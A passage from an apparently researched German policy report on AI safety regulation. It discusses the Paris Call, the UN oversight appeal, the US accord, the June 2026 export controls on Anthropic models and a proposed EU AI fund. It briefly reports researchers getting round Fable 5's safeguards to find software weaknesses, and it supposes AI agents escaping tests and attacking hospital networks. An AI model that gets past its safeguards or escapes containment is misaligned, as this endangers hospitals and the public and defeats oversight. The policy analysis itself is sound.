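Taken literally, this limit would be stricter than the AI Act, which requires human oversight mainly for high-risk systems. It would also hinder the autonomous transport and automated administration that the AfD's own motion promotes. A driverless bus, for example, cannot wait for a human decision before it brakes. The signatories probably meant decisions such as refusing a benefit or making an arrest. If so, their position is close to the Left's.

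### Disagreements about facts and about priorities

Evidence could settle part of this dispute. Wildberger and the AfD treat law as a major reason why German companies fall behind. But Jünger and colleagues also blame electricity prices, scarce venture capital, poor digital infrastructure and the slow path from university research to products. If these matter more, looser rules for AI would help very little. Researchers could survey companies that moved abroad or found their first customers there about which obstacle was decisive, which would provide better evidence than one founder's story.

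Whether customers pay for safety is also a factual question. If tested models sell better even where no law requires the tests, safety gives developers the competitive advantage Wildberger describes, and Schätzl has less reason to worry. Evidence on how much developers test is harder to get, because outsiders mostly learn what the companies choose to publish. Even people who doubt that the state should prescribe the tests therefore have a reason to support a reporting duty. It would cost less than a full set of safety requirements and would show whether such requirements are necessary.

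Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. People differ on whether they would rather risk an unnecessary rule that delays useful products or a missing rule that may allow a preventable attack. Those who expect a serious attack within a few years will accept delays, while those who expect German industry to decline will not. People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. The Greens want developers of powerful systems to meet requirements before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous. Wildberger warned against removing every risk in advance, so he would at least sometimes let a product go ahead and deal with problems later.

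The government and the Greens both say they want safety and growth. In motion 21/6825, printed before the summer's incidents became an issue in the Bundestag, the Greens ask for strong, independent supervisors and stronger European AI companies. Wildberger calls safety a competitive advantage. The two sides' differences are clearer when these aims conflict, as they did over the AI Act's timetable, which the government helped to relax and the Greens wanted to keep.

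## International rules and European independence in AI

Most companies that build the most capable AI models are in the United States. A German law can bind a hospital that uses such a model, but it has little power over the company in California that built it. To address this problem, Brantner called in September for international standards and supervision to restrain foreign developers, and for a European fund of at least 100 billion euros to make Europe less dependent on them.

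### Three ways to influence foreign developers

A state can agree on common rules with the countries where AI developers are based, which then apply those rules to their own companies. It can also admit to its market only models that meet its conditions, as the EU does through the AI Act. Or it can build its own models and computing centres, so that it can turn down a foreign model and still have one to use. Politicians who call for digital sovereignty in AI usually mean this last option.

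These approaches can conflict. A government that keeps an American model off its market may annoy the government it wants an agreement with. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. Market control also hurts a country without models of its own, because its companies lose a tool they cannot replace. And a country that has just spent billions on catching up will be reluctant to sign an agreement that slows everyone down while that country is still behind.

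International rules and European independence can also support each other. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, gave countries a commercial reason to join by restricting trade in ozone-depleting substances with non-members. European states and a few partners could similarly agree to allow only independently tested AI models into their markets. This would work only if their joint market were too valuable for American developers to give up.

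### What international oversight could mean

A shared standard only specifies how to do something. British and German testers checking whether an agent can break into a hospital's network could agree to use the same copy of the network, give the agent thirty attempts and publish the success rate in the same form. Each country would still decide for itself whether a 10% success rate was acceptable.

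Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's test in place of its own. This spares developers repeated tests, but a careless tester in one country puts all the others at risk. The aviation authorities in Europe and the United States largely accept each other's aircraft certificates. The American authority had left much of the checking of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and 346 people died when two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. The European authority then insisted on its own review before it let the model fly again.

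An international inspection body would send its own officials to AI developers. Supporters often point to the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna, whose inspectors check nuclear material against each country's records. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council. The United States and China both have a veto there, so a similar arrangement for AI could expose a violation in either country but could hardly punish it.

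Inspectors would also find trained models harder to count than uranium, because a model is a set of files that anyone with access can copy. Large data centres are easier to find, and their records could show who trained a model and with how much computing power, which would help to enforce a limit on training. Such records would have been less useful in dealing with the incidents of summer 2026, which involved models that already existed.

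According to reports, Brantner asked for standards and oversight without choosing between them. Europe already has a version of both, since the AI Office supervises model developers on behalf of 27 countries. Extending them beyond Europe would require the cooperation of governments that have so far agreed to much less.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company executives and researchers, many of them by video. They discussed a declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).

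Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway were the first states to sign the Paris declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists them alongside ten companies and four civil society groups. The next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It listed nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and gave no reason for the change.

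According to a dpa-AFX report on BÖRSE ONLINE, the French presidency named leaders from eight countries besides France, and all eight countries were among the signatories by the following day. Germany is on neither list, though the call remains open for signature. The German government apparently did not take part in the meeting. The presidency's list also had no official EU representative, and the agency asked in a subheading whether the initiative was bypassing the EU.

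Germany's absence is weak evidence that the government dislikes the content. In October it had told the Bundestag that it supported common safety standards, and in February 2025 it had signed the closing declaration of an earlier summit in Paris. MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025) reports that around 60 countries supported that declaration, including China but not the United States or Britain. In November 2026, Britain signed but China and Germany did not, although Black Forest Labs, a developer of image generators from Freiburg, did.

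Several of the promises relate to the summer's incidents. Developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use, which the AI Act may not cover because of its research exemption. The signatories want to share information about serious cyber incidents and loss of control over AI systems. Governments acknowledge that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. A German hospital attacked by an AI agent from California would benefit from such a rule.

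Signatories promise to follow rigorous safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this adds little if a developer's home country has set none. The developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the text does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

National authorities are supposed to check compliance, with help from independent evaluators. The declaration sets no penalty for a signatory that breaks its commitments and creates no international body. It proposes exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so signatories have not yet agreed that they need one.

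In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that the signatories set no common limits on risk. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Stanciuc also reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak.

That criticism is right about enforcement, but the call could still be useful as a shared standard. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format and collect them in a public repository. A German tester could then compare a British result with a Japanese one, even if Germany never signed. In the Canadian copy, the signatories ask for quick results on transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French and Dutch copies add "verification" to that list, which is a small sign of movement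 on checking.

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Germany, the United States and China all belong to the G20, so the forum would include countries that did not join the Paris text. Each of them would also have a chance to weaken the standards.

Germany has made more progress with France alone. Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security* reports that the two governments agreed that their AI safety institutes will work together with the responsible ministries. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) dates the announcement to 17 July and describes the partnership as an addition to EU and UN frameworks. Once they know each other's methods, the institutes could eventually accept each other's tests. This would mainly save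 the institutes work, because neither has any power over American developers.

### The UN deadline and the American accord

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His call is the closest match to Brantner's demand because it includes oversight and addresses every country.

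Guterres' deadline is only an appeal so far, since the UN Secretary-General cannot bind any state. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue it. The EU took more than three years to bring the AI Act from the Commission's first draft into force, even though its members already shared a parliament and a court. In one year, UN members could perhaps agree on principles and a timetable for negotiations, but a treaty with inspectors would be surprising.

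Some campaigners want Germany to take the initiative itself. About 90 people demonstrated at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November, the day before the federal government's digital summit. In PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), the organisers call on Germany to start and negotiate an international agreement with EU members and partners such as Britain, and cite the support of 153 professors for such an appeal. A group of willing states can start sooner than the UN, but most of the developers the proposal is aimed at would be outside the group.

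The United States chose a voluntary arrangement with companies, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September, four days after the Bundestag debate. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX later agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

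| | Paris Call | UN call | American accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has agreed | Nine states and nine companies on the Dutch list of 10 November | Nobody yet | The US government and six companies |
| Who checks compliance | National authorities and independent evaluators | Independent overseers, if countries create them | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| What follows a breach | No penalty in the text | Nothing yet | No fixed penalty, because the commitments are voluntary |
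| Germany's role | Not on the list of signatories | UN member | None |

The American accord has the nearest deadlines and covers Google and Meta, which did not sign in Paris. But a company that pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one. Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 with 1.9 billion euros missing after its auditors had approved its accounts for years. A regulator that appointed the auditors or checked their work would reduce this risk.

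German users could still benefit from the accord, because they use the same models as Americans. American companies have a reason to take their voluntary commitments to the US government seriously, since it showed in June how quickly it could stop one of them from offering its best models. But the German government has no say in the minimum standards and no right to see what the auditors find.

### The export controls of June 2026

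Export controls let a state restrict who abroad may receive weapons or sensitive technology. In motion 21/6825, dated 2 July 2026, the Greens opened their argument for European independence with an export control decision. The motion lists 21 deputies as authors, starting with Rebecca Lenhard, Sandra Detzer and Konstantin von Notz, along with the whole parliamentary group. Brantner is not listed individually, but she took up the motion's figure of 100 billion euros in September.

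Bündnis 90/Die Grünen write in the motion that the US administration put Anthropic's newest models under export controls in June and that foreign users therefore no longer have access to them. They call this a renewed wake-up call for Europe.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the company received the order on 12 June at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The order barred every foreign national from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not check its users' nationality, it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

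But the Greens' description was already partly out of date when they submitted it. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, had only been available to selected partners. The government had approved its return for some American organisations on 26 June, and at the end of June Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to partners abroad.

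The dispute was about safety. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic replied that several less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. It then trained a new filter that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests.

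Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, and the government had not explained its concern to the company in detail in the letter. There was also no agreed measure of how serious such a bypass is. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft measure would assess how much a bypass adds to what an attacker can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to find and use.

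Such a scale is becoming a shared standard, and American companies are writing the first draft. European governments could still influence it, but they would need testers with enough experience to identify the draft's errors.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter from the commerce secretary listing what Anthropic had agreed to, including working on protocols for future models and reporting malicious activity. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. Some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch". *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

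OpenAI was also affected. Sobhan reports that the company limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners at the government's request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as an escalation in the use of export controls against frontier models.

The interruption probably did little practical damage in Germany. The models had been on sale for only three days when access was cut, so few companies could have built much on them, and access returned after 19 days. An interruption of that length after a year of use could stop a factory's production or leave a hospital without its admissions software. The Greens have good reason to say that Germany should know where it depends on such services. They ask the government for a full inventory of these dependencies in public bodies and critical infrastructure, with binding timetables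 for reducing the most serious ones.

The episode is awkward for anyone who wants strict supervision. A government acted against a powerful model because it feared misuse, before anyone had shown serious harm. Brantner might have welcomed a similar decision from a European supervisor. Anthropic accepted in principle that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. A European authority would face the same objections and need to answer them with more than a letter without details.

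### The fund of 100 billion euros

ПРАЙМ's short account doesn't give a source for the funding Brantner wants, but the motion does. In it, Bündnis 90/Die Grünen ask the German government to support a strong Competitiveness Fund in the EU's next long-term budget, due to run from 2028 to 2034, with at least 100 billion euros for AI and the digital technologies and infrastructure it needs. That would be a large share of the fund, which the Commission has already proposed.

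Spread evenly over seven years, this is about 14.3 billion euros a year. Germany normally pays between a fifth and a quarter of the EU budget, so its share would be around 3 billion euros a year, about sixty times the government's estimate for AI supervision by all German authorities. In July 2025, the Commission originally proposed spending roughly 50 billion euros of the Competitiveness Fund on digital technology of every kind, although some research money from elsewhere in the budget could also go to AI.

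The motion also asks the German government to give up across-the-board cuts to the Commission's plans, so the government would have to change its approach to the negotiations. All member states have to agree on the EU's long-term budget, so a government that wants to protect farm subsidies or pay less overall can block a deal even if it has no objection to AI.

After EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe plans seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, for about 30 billion euros, and that it needs at least 500 billion euros for technological sovereignty in general (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness*, 2026).

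| Sum | Purpose | Period and source |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 billion euros | Seven large computing centres for AI | Planned investment; no end date in Xinhua's report |
| At least 100 billion euros | AI, related digital technology and infrastructure | EU budget for 2028 to 2034, as the Greens propose |
| At least 500 billion euros | European technological sovereignty as a whole | An estimate of need, with no single fund behind it |

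These figures can't be added together, because the Greens' fund could pay for some of the computing centres and both could count towards the 500 billion. The centres would cost an average of about 4.3 billion euros each, so 100 billion would buy 23 of them and leave nothing for staff, electricity or data. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company together invested roughly 400 billion dollars in 2025, much of it in data centres. The Greens' annual sum would be about 4% of that.

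The motion doesn't seem aimed at winning that contest. It argues that Germany's chance lies in smaller, specialised models for industry, which need less data and computing power. It cites a 2025 survey by VDMA, the machinery industry's association, in which 43% of the companies already used AI and another 48% planned to by 2028. More than half expected AI to raise their sales, but companies are often optimistic about their future sales.

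European start-ups may need late-stage funding and customers more than money for computing centres. The motion says Europe has only 9% of the world's late-stage start-up funding, and it cites a finding that just 7% of German start-ups have ever won a public contract. The Greens therefore want ministries to be early customers for European and open-source AI, and they warn against building computing capacity that nobody uses. Buying European software would be cheaper than building a data centre, provided the software was good enough for the work.

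Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced on 2 December that Germany, six other states and the Commission had launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). They want the initiative to combine public computing capacity with private investment in a research laboratory. The idea resembles the Greens' demand for a leading European research infrastructure, although the Greens wanted to build on existing networks. Of the seven states, Finland, France and the Netherlands also appear on the November lists of signatories to the Paris Call, but Germany does not.

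### Whether independence brings control

Independence helps if a foreign government cuts off access, because nobody in Washington can remotely switch off a model that runs on a company's own computers in Leipzig. The protection is incomplete, since most of the chips for such computers are American designs and a future order could cover those too. The model doesn't have to be European. A German company can keep using an open model it has downloaded from another country, at least until it needs an update.

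European authorities would have more control over dangerous AI if its developer had its staff, computers and bank accounts in the EU. If the developer's AI agent broke into a German hospital's computer systems, prosecutors could search the company's offices and question its engineers without asking American authorities for help. The developer also could not easily threaten to leave the European market if most of its customers were there.

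But this control would cover only European developers. Criminals can attack a hospital with any model they can get hold of, and an agent that escapes from a test in California could attack it regardless of which model the hospital uses. The smaller industrial models the Greens favour would do even less to prevent such attacks. They could make a factory less dependent on American suppliers, but they are not the models that most worry a safety supervisor.

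A European alternative would indirectly affect American developers by making it easier for the EU to use its power over its own market. Suppose a foreign model has a fault that could cause 20 billion euros of damage, and taking it off the market for repairs would cost European companies 1 billion euros because they have no substitute. Ordering its withdrawal is then worthwhile only if the chance of the damage is above 5%. If a European model could fill most of the gap and reduce the cost to 200 million euros, that threshold would fall to 1%, so a regulator could act on weaker evidence.

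The strongest objection to the fund is that it could make the people who write the rules less willing to be strict. A government that has invested billions in a developer loses money, and probably some prestige, when a safety test delays that developer's next model. It may start to see strict rules as an advantage for American developers.

Something similar happened in November 2023, even without a stake of that size. During the final negotiations on the AI Act, Germany, France and Italy unsuccessfully opposed binding rules for the models that underlie other AI products, proposing that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had a promising developer in Mistral, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. A wish to protect national companies very probably played a part, though the three governments had other reasons too, such as a fear of regulating a young technology too early.

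Supporters of European AI often use the language of competition. At a technology summit in Paris in early December, eight European corporate groups joined forces to "win the AI race", as the headline of Euronews' *Sommet des Tech Creators à Paris* (2026) put it. Schätzl complained about this kind of race in September, and a European developer that started late would feel the pressure more than most.

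Supporters of the fund can reply that the AI race is already under way and would not slow down without Europe. They can also point out that the state both owns and supervises railways and energy companies, with separate authorities inspecting them. The Greens recognize the need for this separation, since their motion asks for independent supervisors as well as the money. How well this works depends on whether the investing ministry can instruct the supervisor or cut its budget.

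Their best reply is that public money can come with conditions. The EU could fund only developers that let state testers examine each model before release, isolate dangerous tests properly and report every incident. A funding contract can require this without a change to the AI Act, and it can cover models still in development. The conditions would not bind developers that refuse the money, including the American companies, but they would show whether a developer can work under such rules and still sell its models.

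The EU would also have to enforce the conditions after the first serious breach. If it funded several developers, it could drop one that hid an incident and keep funding the others. If it put most of the 100 billion euros into a single European champion, the developer would know that the EU could not end the payments without giving up the independence it had paid for.
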